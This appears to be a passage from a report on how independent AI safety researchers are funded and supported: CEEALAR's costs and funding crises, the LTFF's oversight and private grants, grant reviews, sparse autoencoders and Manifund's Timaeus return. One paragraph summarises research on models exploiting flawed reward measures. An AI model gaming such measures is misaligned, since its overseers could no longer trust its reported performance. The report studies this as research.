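| Period | Published figures | Per resident per month | Six months | Residents for $50,000 |
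|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to October 2020 | £170,200 for about 11,800 person-days | About £440 | About $3,500 | 14 |
| Late 2023 | £12,500 a month for 20 grantees | £625 | About $4,900 | 10 |
| 2026 (planned) | £270,000 for about 20 residents | £1,125 | About $8,900 | 5 or 6 |

On the 2026 budget, six months at CEEALAR costs less than a fifth as much as the stipend. This may overstate the cost of an ordinary stay, because the budget also covers a fellowship, two hackathons and an expansion. But the budget is uncertain. *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (Ujvari et al., 2025) also reports a funding gap of £330,000, or about 90 percent of the projected budget. That implies a budget of about £367,000, at which the stipend would pay for only four residents.

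The comparison also leaves out the cost of the building, for which Colbourn paid about £132,000, including the survey and legal fees. A 7 percent annual return on that sum would add only about £39 per resident per month, but old buildings need repairs, and the roof alone needed £30,000 of work in 2025.

The larger omissions concern the resident. Unlike a free room, a stipend can cover a flight to a conference, health insurance, a child's expenses or the rent on a home the researcher wants to keep, and the researcher may be able to save some of it for the gap before the next grant. Most residents also have to pay to get to Blackpool, which is 60 to 90 minutes from Manchester and four hours from London, so regular meetings with researchers there would take a lot of time and money.

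A researcher who already has a stipend can stay at CEEALAR, in Blackpool, as a paying guest from £30 a night. At that rate, six months would cost about £5,500 ($7,200), leaving $42,800 of a $50,000 stipend before tax. A researcher willing to live there could therefore make a stipend last much longer, and their payments would help subsidize other residents.

### Repeated threats of closure

Colbourn paid for the first period himself, and CEEALAR has struggled to find a steady funder since. In autumn 2019, it cost about £5,700 a month to run and was nearly out of money. It was still in talks with the Long-Term Future Fund and EA Grants, a CEA program. Colbourn expected to tell residents that from December 1 they would have to pay rent or leave. He feared each departure would raise the cost per person and drive out more people. Donors then gave about £9,500 and residents paid about £4,000 they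 owed, which was enough to keep the hotel open until February.

Nicole Ross, who evaluated applications for EA Grants, explained publicly why she was not keen to cover the hotel's general costs. She had concerns about its management, including its choice of guests and projects, and about its handling of a staffing issue and the press. She offered to help it hire a good manager and to consider paying part of the manager's salary if someone else covered the running costs. Colbourn thought the criticism about the press was a little unfair. EA Grants was soon winding down, which ended the possibility of it funding the salary.

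Larger funders later supported CEEALAR. The FTX Future Fund gave it $125,000 in May 2022, and Jaan Tallinn gave $224,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that year. In 2023 the SFF, which had been CEEALAR's largest donor, turned it down. A winter fundraiser missed its target (CEEALAR, 2024, *Celebrating 2023*). CEEALAR had just over a month's money left when it received an emergency grant from AISTOF, a fund for AI safety projects. EA Funds' infrastructure fund then paid for another year, and by July 2024 CEEALAR had enough for about a year and a half (CEEALAR, 2024).

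By November 2025, CEEALAR was again down to about four months of funding. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed it among places to consider donating to. But as a recommender for the SFF that year, he had given low priority to developing talent, partly because he expected others to fund it. If enough funders reason that way, a place like CEEALAR can go unfunded even though most of them think well of it.

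CEEALAR was still taking applications in spring 2026, and the organizers of *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* chose it for a four-day event that September. CEEALAR doesn't seem to have announced how it closed its funding gap. Its residents can avoid some of the grant applications described earlier, but their housing depends on a charity that has often been a few months from closing.

### What residents achieved

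By October 2020, CEEALAR had counted 102 forum posts, five published papers and two preprints by its residents. Three residents had gotten internships and five had gotten jobs at effective altruist organizations, and two had won PhD places.

For many of the outputs, CEEALAR also published an estimate of the chance that the work would have happened without it. The estimate was 25 percent for Michele Campolo's posts on goal-directedness in AI, so CEEALAR probably deserves much of the credit for them. It was 90 percent or more for most of David Kristoffersson's work on existential risk, and Michael Aird had mostly written two of the three forum posts listed under his name before he arrived. In an earlier summary, the EA Hotel credited itself with over half of the value of its residents' outputs, but that estimate relied on residents' self-reports.

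The best examples of the CEEALAR hotel's impact are organizations. Linda Linsefors said that AI Safety Support, a small charity that later ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF, probably would not have existed without the hotel. The organizers of ML4Good UK, which runs short AI safety courses, met at the hotel, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organization. In late 2025, ML4Good had an 18-month grant to run 18 courses. A CEEALAR representative said ML4Good was plausibly the hotel's largest effect.

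The more recent statistics are weaker evidence. Ujvari and colleagues reported that residents were 106 percent more productive than they would have been elsewhere, and that 89 percent considered CEEALAR more impactful than EA Global, the movement's main conference. All guests must fill in a survey before they leave, and the introduction to CEEALAR's *End of Stay Report* tells them that their answers help show funders that the hotel works. People who have just had months of cheap housing are unlikely to answer critically after reading that. CEEALAR planned to start following up with former residents after 6, 12 and 24 months, which would provide much better evidence.

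### Objections to the hotel

Blackpool has no cluster of senior alignment researchers. When Colbourn first proposed the hotel, a commenter worried that without experienced people on site it would mainly support lower-quality work. CEEALAR offers the company of 15 to 20 people with similar interests, which should ease the isolation many independent researchers report, but beginners can't teach each other skills that none of them has. The staff planned to add mentors from partner organizations in 2026. Ryan Kidd of MATS offered resources and accreditation if someone started a similar program in Blackpool, and Attila Ujvari, the hotel's new director, said he would get in touch. Mentors could visit or work by video call, though either would be much less useful than having them work in the same building every day.

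A second worry is that the hotel attracts people whom other funders have turned down. In 2019 a forum user who had booked a stay there framed the question as a bet in the post *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel*. In the example, £60,000 pays for either one researcher good enough to be hired by an established organization or ten hotel residents. Assuming each resident either matches that researcher or produces nothing useful, funding the residents is the better choice only if each has more than a 10 percent chance of matching the researcher.

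The forum user thought the odds favored the hotel, because organizations were rejecting many capable people. A commenter who had invested in startups disagreed. He expected the top 5 percent of new projects to be worth more than ten times the average. He could easily imagine that the hotel mostly attracted people who weren't good enough for the best organizations.

At the 2026 budget, $50,000 pays for between five and six residents for six months, so each would need about an 18 percent chance of matching the person who would otherwise get the stipend. Costs were lower in 2023, and the required chance was about 10 percent. The calculation assumes that failed projects do no harm, which some of the hotel's critics disputed.

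CEEALAR's best reply is that it doesn't have to choose residents well at the start. Staff see residents work every day and can decline to extend a stay after six weeks, when a bad choice has cost about £1,600. A funder who pays a six-month stipend in advance can't end support that early. Some residents had other options. Derek Foster, for example, got a job at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, after his first stay and kept it when he came back to live at the hotel.

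This close observation worsens the risks of CEEALAR being both a home and a workplace. The people who decide whether residents can stay may also eat dinner with them, and someone who falls out with a staff member could lose their housing, their office and most of their local friends at once. During the 2019 funding crisis, one commenter pointed out that if a couple at the hotel broke up, both might stay on, whereas in an ordinary shared apartment one would probably leave quickly. Another thought that living with colleagues or funders carried predictable risks.

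Ross had also mentioned the potential for interpersonal problems at the hotel, and Colbourn replied that most universities house large numbers of students together. That is true, but CEEALAR also decides on its residents' extensions, while a university's housing office doesn't decide which students pass. In 2025 a friend of Ujvari's wrote that he knew of no serious incident at CEEALAR and that the living and working areas were well separated. Separate areas help people stop working in the evening, but they don't change CEEALAR's control over both housing and extensions.

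### Offices without bedrooms

A shared office gives independent researchers company without making them depend on anyone for housing. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on AI, nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, runs hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. According to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, applicants can request a grant, office space, computing power or any combination of these. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, and individuals can apply. The current deadline is October 31, 2026, and reviews take about three months, so a researcher who applies now should not expect an answer before late January.

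Foresight strongly prefers people who will work from a hub regularly or come for concentrated periods, and it considers requests for money without workspace only in exceptional cases. It also wants projects that use AI as their main tool. Its current priorities include computers owned by individuals or communities, insurance against AI risks, and AI-driven work in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. A researcher developing a mathematical theory of agents would have trouble matching these priorities, even though one of Foresight's criteria is reducing existential risk from AI.

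Some offices focus more narrowly on AI safety. FAR Labs, FAR.AI's shared office in Berkeley, has taken independent researchers as well as organizations. So has the London Initiative for Safe AI, whose members have included Apollo Research. Independents at these offices work near senior people, which they can't do in Blackpool, but they still have to pay rent in two very expensive areas. The offices are therefore most useful to researchers who already have a good stipend, while CEEALAR is most useful to those with little or no money.

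## Working alone: isolation, supervision and accountability

Even in a shared office, nobody is responsible for reading an independent researcher's drafts. An employer or doctoral supervisor normally helps choose a problem, criticizes the work early, sets deadlines, provides colleagues who know the same methods, and notices when a project has failed. Independent researchers on stipends have to find other sources of this support or work without it.

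### What researchers lose without a supervisor

Many newcomers choose a problem badly. John Wentworth wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that their most common mistake is having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are, or how their work would address them. A good supervisor would probably catch this in the first few meetings. Wentworth recommends an exercise, based on questions the mathematician Richard Hamming put to chemists at Bell Labs, in which researchers ask themselves what the most important problems in alignment are and how they are going to solve them. But a beginner may not be able to tell whether the answers are any good.

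Researchers who run experiments can also pick a sensible problem and find that a company has already solved it. In *my ai safety independent research engineer path so far*, an independent engineer warns that a group at Google or OpenAI can make a project outdated within weeks. The engineer recommends choosing projects that take one or two months rather than six or more, and getting senior researchers or the community to approve them first. Recent papers often suggest suitable questions. This advice is sensible for someone with little computing power, but it leads people toward small questions that others have already posed, which is nearly the opposite of what Wentworth wanted independents to do.

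Independent researchers find it hard to get early criticism. After narrowly missing out on jobs at research organizations in London, one forum commenter spent nine months building skills and a few more doing independent research. They learned a lot from having to build all their own tools. But without feedback from more experienced people, their ideas developed slowly, and they struggled to know when to drop one.

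According to Wentworth, experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, because there are too many to read and explaining what is wrong takes a lot of work. An author who gets no replies therefore can't tell whether experts rejected the idea or never saw it. Wentworth says people are much more likely to respond to a private message asking for their opinion.

Strangers sometimes help independent researchers by criticizing their work. In *Research Without Permission*, a writer with no affiliation describes posting ideas in online AI communities and loving the criticism, because it came from people with no reason to be nice. But a stranger who finds a mistake in one post doesn't know what the author tried last month and may never read the next post.

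A stipend often has only one firm deadline, the day the money runs out. Someone with a six-month grant could spend five months reading before anyone noticed. The engineer's advice to their past self includes splitting time 60/40 between theory and practice, not 90/10, which suggests they spent too long reading.

Colleagues also save time. deco, who moved into AI safety after years of app development, describes in *deco's quick takes* writing code in pairs with people who knew much more about machine learning. deco thought that having someone explain an unfamiliar concept taught twice as much as struggling alone. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible for experimental work, where a beginner can lose a day to a problem that a colleague could fix in minutes.

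Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* shows how long someone can continue on a path that isn't working. He spent four years trying, funded for part of that time by Paul Christiano, and wrote that people had treated him well and that he was the only one who should have acted differently. When a reader suggested that he could have gained machine learning experience in an ordinary job first, Möhn agreed and couldn't remember why he had dismissed the idea. He added that he would still have needed to ask an engineer or researcher at a company what such jobs required. A supervisor might have arranged that conversation in his first year.

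A reader of Wentworth's post worried about people who long for the lifestyle and title of an independent researcher. The reader had once been one of them, and thought many needed someone to urge caution. People with a manager usually have someone to do that.

### The case for working alone

Wentworth values being free of academic habits, as well as having the freedom to develop new framings. He says his university explicitly taught him to invent claims about how research would help the world, and that academics do this routinely. He publishes most of his work on LessWrong, so he doesn't need a journal to accept it or a department to count it toward promotion.

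Adam Gleave and Linda Linsefors debated independent research during a 2020 Q&A with the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Gleave, then a manager, liked funding people who were nearly ready for a job, but was hesitant about a large share of the field working independently for long. He thought organizations offered huge advantages in structure and mentorship. Linsefors replied that the founders of the existing alignment organizations had no alignment mentors, and that current independent researchers had more support than those founders did. She also thought it healthy for a minority of researchers to be free of the pressures of academia and well-known companies. Her example shows that people can succeed without a mentor, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because it leaves out people who worked alone and failed.

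Linchuan Zhang made a more political argument for independence in a 2024 appeal for donations to the LTFF. AI companies fund a large fraction of technical safety research, and people who hope to work for one may avoid criticizing it. Zhang wanted some researchers outside the companies who could say when a company was acting irresponsibly, though he admitted that the LTFF had nowhere near enough money to balance the companies' influence. Independence only partly solves this problem, because a researcher on a six-month grant may also hope for a job at one of these companies.

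Independent researchers are also under pressure to publish, since, as Wentworth says, writing about their strategy is partly how they get paid. They have to convince a few fund managers, who often read the same forum, though they may not have to please journal reviewers. This way of getting funded suits people who write easily and enjoy arguing in public.

Marius Hobbhahn recommended independence more selectively in *Some advice on independent research*. He thought a period of independent research, usually less than a year, most obviously suited master's and PhD students whose main research was on something else, because they already had some research skills. It could also suit people like Wentworth, whose agendas no institution was prioritizing, though Hobbhahn thought they should eventually move into a mentorship position.

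People can burn out even when they work near others. The post *what happens after we bring people into ai safety* describes burnout and isolation among participants in Generator, a residency at Constellation, an AI safety center in Berkeley. It cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59 percent reported burnout and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. The published percentages don't separate independents from employees, so they can't show whether working alone makes burnout more common.

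### What funders ask for after they pay

US Treasury rules require a private foundation that funds an individual's project to get a report at least once a year, and to try to recover misused money. These rules did not apply to the LTFF, which belonged to public charities.

In 2020 the LTFF still required every grantee to submit a progress report showing how they had spent the money. A manager told donors that the fund evaluated past work in detail only when a grantee applied for renewal. The managers also reviewed some other grants informally, especially controversial ones and those that seemed to have gone very well or badly. They thought many grants were too small to justify a full evaluation. Gleave said the fund also lacked the capacity to work more actively with grantees.

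The renewal decision therefore served as a performance review. Gleave said the fund would renew a grant if the researcher was making strong progress and working independently was still their best option. He added that the bar for renewal tended to be higher than for a first grant, because the managers were willing to take a risk on someone new but not to continue a project that clearly wasn't working.

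But many grantees never came up for renewal, although in an earlier exchange a manager had expected many to reapply, which would give the fund good coverage. Of the 46 people named in the research stipends for January 2022 to April 2023, only six received another such stipend in the following year's list. Others may have reapplied and been rejected, and the fund would have reviewed their work too. The fund had the least reason to look closely at people who found a job or gave up, but their cases would have taught it a lot about whether its grants worked.

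In 2023 readers asked how many recipients of study grants were doing useful work several years later. Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, had no public data to share. He said informal checks suggested the grants were often useful, and he hoped to have more concrete data within a few months. The LTFF was trying to involve outside evaluators, but it doesn't seem to have published the results before it closed.

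As a cheap alternative, one forum user suggested that the fund automatically send grantees a form with their original plans, ask them to fill in what they had achieved, and check a random sample of the answers. This would still have relied mainly on self-assessment, but it would have covered people who didn't reapply.

Applicants can't easily find out what the LTFF expected of grantees after payment. EA Funds' *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 45 questions, mostly for donors, and none are about a grantee's later duties. EA Funds also doesn't seem to have published a rule on when an individual must return money.

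Under Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, students who reduce their enrollment without planning to finish later must by default return a proportional share of the money for tuition and living costs. Students can usually delay or extend a grant by up to six months in total, and must report any other award above $1,000 for the same costs. These rules are easier to apply to students than to independent researchers because a university records enrollment. A funder has no similar record of a researcher who stops working after two months.

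Open Philanthropy dropped the detailed follow-up it had first planned for its grants in general. Its staff typically call grantees about every six months to discuss progress and problems, then write internal notes on what they learned. That schedule is reasonable for an organization with a multi-year grant, but someone with a six-month stipend would get the first call just as the money ran out.

Manifund relies more on public scrutiny. Anyone can use a project's public page to compare the researcher's plan with the later results. But a regrantor with a full-time job may not have time to do so, and outsiders have no obligation to. Zhang also objected that because everything on Manifund is public, applicants can't share private information that might help their case.

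LTFF grantees had more privacy but often little support. Zhang wrote in 2024 that "the experience of being a grantee can often be quite poor" and that this made him sad. He was glad that training programs now gave more people mentors and an organization around them.

### Grants that donors cannot see

Until late 2021, donors could usually look up what an LTFF grantee had promised to do. That November, EA Funds made public reports optional. In *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, abergal and Jonas_ (2021) said that requesting privacy would very rarely affect an individual's chances of funding but might slightly hurt an established organization's. Asya Bergal, who posts as abergal, said several people had told the fund they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Some might worry about future jobs, or not want others to know they had asked for money for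 mental health support.

The 52 grantees who chose not to appear in the LTFF's report for 2022 and early 2023 received $1.41 million, about 12 percent of the money granted. If each had one grant, they accounted for 16 percent of the grants. They received about $27,000 each on average, well below the fund's overall average.

In the comments on the 2023 report, one person sympathized with people early in their careers who didn't want a small grant to link them publicly to effective altruism. A fund manager felt more conflicted, because almost all grantees were already deeply involved in that community, so privacy mostly hid an existing connection. Another commenter suggested allowing junior researchers and people with small grants to use pseudonyms, but expecting more openness from someone paid at a rate of $200,000 a year. That seems a fair compromise, since donors lose little by not knowing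 who received $3,000 for a course but have more reason to ask about a full salary.

The fund also considered letting donors restrict their money to public grants. A commenter replied that this would change little, because the fund could use everyone else's donations for private grants. That is true only while most donations are unrestricted. In an example from the fund's side, private grants make up 10 percent of spending and donors restrict 80 percent of the money. Half of the unrestricted donations would then go to private grants, which could put off the donors who gave them.

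Devon Fritz, a forum user, had earlier suggested publishing the total for each type of private grant without naming anyone. He doubted that personal mental health support was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, and wanted to know whether his donations paid for it. Bergal liked the suggestion but thought some grantees would want even more privacy. Publishing totals would have answered Fritz's question but not addressed concerns about conflicts of interest.

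In April 2022, Parikh tried to reassure donors by saying that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders. This is hard to reconcile with the LTFF's later report, which counts the 52 as the fund's own grantees and mentions only two referrals to other funders. Private donors may have paid for some of the 52, but the report doesn't include this. In November 2022, after FTX collapsed, a reader asked whether the fund still expected the public's trust without disclosing its grants, and apparently got no reply in that discussion.

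### Coaches, mentors and small teams

The LTFF funded some of the support that independent researchers lacked. In February 2022, it gave JJ Hepburn $80,000 for health coaching, to make people working on AI safety healthier and more productive. A year later, it gave Carson Jones $10,000 for up to a year of one-on-one conversations to help alignment researchers improve their research ability.

Hepburn's grant would have paid for about 16 months of research at the median stipend rate of $60,000 a year. The fund's research stipends supported roughly 27 people at a time in that period. If Hepburn had coached all of them for a year, raising their output by about 5 percent would have added as much research as spending the grant on stipends. That seems possible, but the fund doesn't appear to have published how many people either coach helped, or any measure of their work before and after coaching.

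Other grants let a junior researcher work with a particular mentor. Max Kaufmann received $45,000 to spend nine months working with Owain Evans and others, and Alan Chan received $12,321 for a four-month research visit to David Krueger. The published descriptions mention no fee for the mentors, so the number of such arrangements presumably depends on how much time senior people are willing to give. In 2020 Gleave estimated that most AI safety organizations could grow only 10 to 30 percent a year while mentoring new staff properly, so they had little time for outsiders. MATS has since made mentoring more widely available.

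Peer groups are cheaper. The fund gave Neil Crawford $10,000 for a year of gatherings to discuss AI safety, and Wyatt Tessari $87,000 to connect and expand the field in Canada. Members can comment on each other's drafts, but beginners may miss mistakes that an expert would notice.

In small teams, people who know the project can criticize it every day. The LTFF paid Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin $125,000 to study why neural networks develop separate parts for separate tasks. In January 2023, it gave Bushnaq $72,560 for two people to continue this research. It also gave Alexander Turner's team of five $115,411, partly for office space and travel. Bushnaq's second grant suggests that the fund's managers liked the first project's progress, but it doesn't show that working as a team caused that progress.

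The evidence for all these remedies comes mainly from participants and their funders. Nobody seems to have compared similar researchers with and without a coach, mentor or team. Mentoring probably has the strongest case, because research training in most sciences already depends on it and independent researchers often complain that they lack experienced feedback. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated Joseph Bloom's application to the LTFF, thought people were generally more productive in an organization than alone, and advised Bloom to apply for jobs as well. He supported the stipend partly because those jobs were so competitive that Bloom might not get one.

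### Checking the research itself

A progress report can show a funder that a researcher worked hard and spent the money as promised, but the researcher's theorem may still be wrong. Finding the error takes someone who understands the work and has a reason to examine it closely. Journals and conferences arrange for this through peer review. Independent researchers can submit papers too, and the LTFF gave one anonymous grantee $26,000 for software engineering to revise and resubmit a paper on reinforcement learning. Researchers who keep their grants private can still publish their papers for others to check.

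Review is less dependable for conceptual work posted on a forum, where readers choose what to criticize. Wentworth compares alignment to optics before Newton, which Thomas Kuhn described as a field where every writer had to start again from the foundations. Critics in such a field may dispute an author's assumptions without checking whether the conclusions follow from them.

Other researchers can check experiments by repeating them. Matthew Gray, an LTFF guest manager, gave this as a main advantage of interpretability research when he explained a $195,000 grant to Leap Laboratories, a new organization in that field. But repeating someone else's experiment takes time, and a researcher who needs a new result before the next grant application has little reason to do it.

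The LTFF paid for some review of alignment research in 2022 and early 2023. It gave Sam Marks's team of three $26,000 to review alignment agendas for three weeks, and Jack Ryan $25,000 to evaluate theoretical ones. Quinn Dougherty received $9,000 for a workshop to criticize a new research program and assess whether it could be dangerous. The three grants totaled $60,000, about half a percent of what the fund paid out in that period.

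## What the funded research produced

Funders have published long lists of grants to independent alignment researchers but have seldom evaluated the results. In 2021, one outsider reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) early grants. Most of the later evidence comes from the funders, who write mainly about grants they are pleased with. A few lines of research have produced enough papers that their progress can be traced from the grant to the present.

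### Sempere's review of the early grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which Nuño Sempere published in June 2021, covers the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Ozzie Gooen, who had received grants in both rounds, suggested the project. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, then judged whether the grant had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He consulted few other people, and aimed to get most of the value of a full evaluation with a fifth of the effort.

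He left out five grants, presumably including Gooen's, worth a total of $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. He sorted the other 23 into five groups.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
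| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with little information also succeeded, the figure would be 17 of 23, or 74 percent. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with no trace online had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent, which is lower than his table implies, and did not explain the difference. He may have measured success by money, since the successful grants received 41 percent of the funding for the grants he evaluated. Or he may have divided the successes by all 28 grants, including the five he hadn't evaluated, which gives 39 percent of the grants and 33 percent of the money. Either way, he counted grants with unknown results as failures. Depending on those results, between 39 and 79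 percent of the 28 grants could have succeeded.

Sempere found his figure intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. The percentages don't show whether it was, because hits-based giving depends on how large the successes are, and a project that did slightly better than expected counts the same in this table as one that changed its field. Robert Miles, who got $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, was in the top group because his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere said it mattered more whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't measure.

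The review also mostly covers other kinds of work. Only five of the 28 grants paid individuals to do or learn technical alignment research. Sempere told a reader that individuals with research projects had mostly done visibly well, and that those who hadn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. He added that he might be calling the plans vague because they had failed. He showed his grant-by-grant notes only to some of the fund's managers, partly to spare people whose projects hadn't worked out, so nobody else can check his ratings or calculate a separate rate for alignment.

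He observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better than the rest. The LTFF occasionally paid for research after it was finished. For example, Zhang and colleagues list grants of $14,880 each to Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas in October 2023, for past work on what happens when an AI system optimizes a flawed measure of what people want.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines a common training method in which developers reward a model for scoring well on a measure of usefulness and penalize it for straying too far from its original behavior. The paper proves that if the measure's errors are occasionally enormous, a model can get an arbitrarily high score without becoming any more useful, despite the penalty. The team also tested some existing measures and found no sign of errors that extreme.

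No comparable outside review of the LTFF seems to have appeared since 2021. Caleb Parikh later said that the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with the results. He was replying to a critic who had gone through the fund's grants and found, among other things, independent researchers whose projects had led to no published papers. Parikh asked for the list to compare it with the fund's internal progress reports. Neither the list nor the reports seem to be public.

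### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The LTFF's most ambitious claim about its grantees' research concerns sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a language model. As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers called activations. Each number is hard to interpret because the model tends to use it for several unrelated things.

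A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites these activations as a mixture of a few features from a much longer list. It converts the activations *x* into feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then uses *f* to build an approximation *x̂* of the original. Researchers train it to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The squared term penalizes a poor approximation, and the sum penalizes using many features at once. The constant *λ* sets the balance between the two penalties. If the method works, each feature responds to something a person can recognize, such as DNA sequences or text in Arabic.

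Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs and two colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. They tested sparse autoencoders on small open models. To score a feature, they had a language model write an explanation of it, then measured how well the explanation predicted when the feature would be active. Their features scored higher than those from several standard methods. The LTFF had been paying Riggs, whom it lists as Logan Smith, for two years. According to Zhang and colleagues, it also awarded Cunningham $35,923 and Ewart $7,929 that October, after the preprint was posted.

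About three weeks after the preprint, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied the same idea to a very small model in much greater depth. Linchuan Zhang wrote in the LTFF's report on the period to March 2024 that the independent researchers' and Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023.

Zhang also published an objection from a senior figure in technical AI safety who had read a draft. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because, unlike the independent work, it contained enough evidence to convince other researchers that the method was worth extending. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing.

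Anthropic could not have done its study in the three weeks between the two papers, so it wasn't copying the grantees. It reflects well on the LTFF that people on modest stipends arrived at the same method as a leading company at about the same time. But without the grants, the field would probably still have had strong evidence for sparse autoencoders a few weeks later. The grantees also had earlier work to build on. Lee Sharkey, one of Cunningham's coauthors, had posted promising early results with two colleagues at Conjecture, an AI company, in December 2022.

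The method has had mixed results since. Anthropic scaled it up to one of its commercial models in 2024, and Google DeepMind released a large collection of sparse autoencoders called Gemma Scope. In March 2025, a DeepMind team reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that the features were worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The team said it would give the method lower priority. Zhang might still call the work important today, but he would have to be more careful about what he said it was useful for.

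Some grants produced software, whose value is easier to see. Manifund (2026) reports that Joseph Bloom used $25,000 from its regrantors to release SAELens, a code library for sparse autoencoders, and to work with DeepMind on Gemma Scope. Regrantors also gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, then a game about interpreting neural networks. It later became an open-source platform that DeepMind and Anthropic use. The grant was Neuronpedia's first funding, so it is more likely to have made a difference. Bloom already had an LTFF grant and might have managed without Manifund.

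Even popular tools like these have lacked secure funding. In the summer of 2025, Manifund regrantors were still making small grants to keep such projects going, including about $7,000 for SAELens and related software and about $18,000 for TransformerLens, another interpretability library.

### Manifund's 53-fold return

In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave about $143,000 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues for a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The group became a research organization called Timaeus. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, an organization that received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

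Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats these grants like investments in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant. That share is $32 million, 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. Multiplying the regrantors' $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund counts as its entire regranting budget to date.

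The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says only $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs. The 20 percent is a guess, though Manifund considers it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.

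Manifund also assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself every year, but doesn't account for early investors' stakes shrinking with each new round, as they would in a real startup. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, of their original stake.

| Version of the calculation | Return | Value of the 2023 regrants |
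|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Only the guaranteed $108 million | 36 times | $5.16 million |
| 10 percent of the full grant credited to Timaeus | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| 20 percent of Timaeus sold each year, with dilution | 27 times | $3.9 million |

Any one of these changes brings the value below $5.2 million, though counting only the guaranteed money leaves it very close to that figure.

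A bigger problem is that the calculation measures money raised, not research. Investors value a startup by the profits they expect, and sales eventually show whether they were right. A grant to a nonprofit mostly reflects what its plans will cost. Resolution intends to spend its money on computing and on researchers, whom it will pay well above nonprofit norms. Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. The $160 million is therefore good evidence that one large funder thinks highly of Resolution's team and plans, but the money has yet to produce results.

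Manifund also chose this example after it knew the outcome, and used it to raise money for its 2026 program. It had an AI tool rank all its past grants in hindsight and published six successes, including the tool's top five. The six grants totaled about $741,000, roughly a seventh of everything the regrantors gave. Manifund compared the winner's value with the cost of the whole program, which is the right test for hits-based giving, so choosing the winner afterwards doesn't by itself invalidate the comparison. But the estimates are very rough, and the highest of many rough estimates is usually too high.

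It's also unclear how much difference the regrantors made. They provided about 24 percent of what Timaeus raised in 2023, and most of the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records another $1,557,000. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a review for Manifund, Richardson (2025) thought Timaeus would probably have found this later money anyway, but he credited the regrants with starting it several months sooner and making its finances more secure. He described the review as "low-confidence hot takes". Hoogland gave the regrantors more credit, saying he was pretty sure that Manifund's public support had helped him win over other funders.

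A skeptic could accept Richardson's view and still find the regrants worthwhile. If Timaeus would never have existed without them, they could be credited with the whole $32 million instead of 24 percent of it. A 16 percent chance that this is true would then be enough to cover the $5.2 million budget. This calculation has the same basic weakness as Manifund's, because it still treats a dollar raised as a dollar of value.

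In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues tracked small language models during training with a measure of how much the weights could change without hurting performance. They found that training went through distinct stages, in which the models learned different skills. Richardson took Timaeus's papers as showing that the approach was worth pursuing, but acknowledged that he understood it only shallowly. An assessment of the research by several specialists with no ties to the group would be better evidence of its value than any of the sums above.

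Timaeus is only partly an example of funding independent researchers. The regrantors paid a small team for a short project before any organization existed, which is close to how the LTFF supports individuals. But two months later, Timaeus was introducing itself as a research organization, and most of its success came after that.

Richardson was more candid about a smaller grant, $9,000 from two regrantors toward Gavin Leech's review of technical AI safety research in 2024. The review seemed as thorough as the previous year's, but it got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong, and the polished version for policymakers never appeared. Neel Nanda, one of the regrantors, was less convinced than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant.

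### Power-seeking theorems

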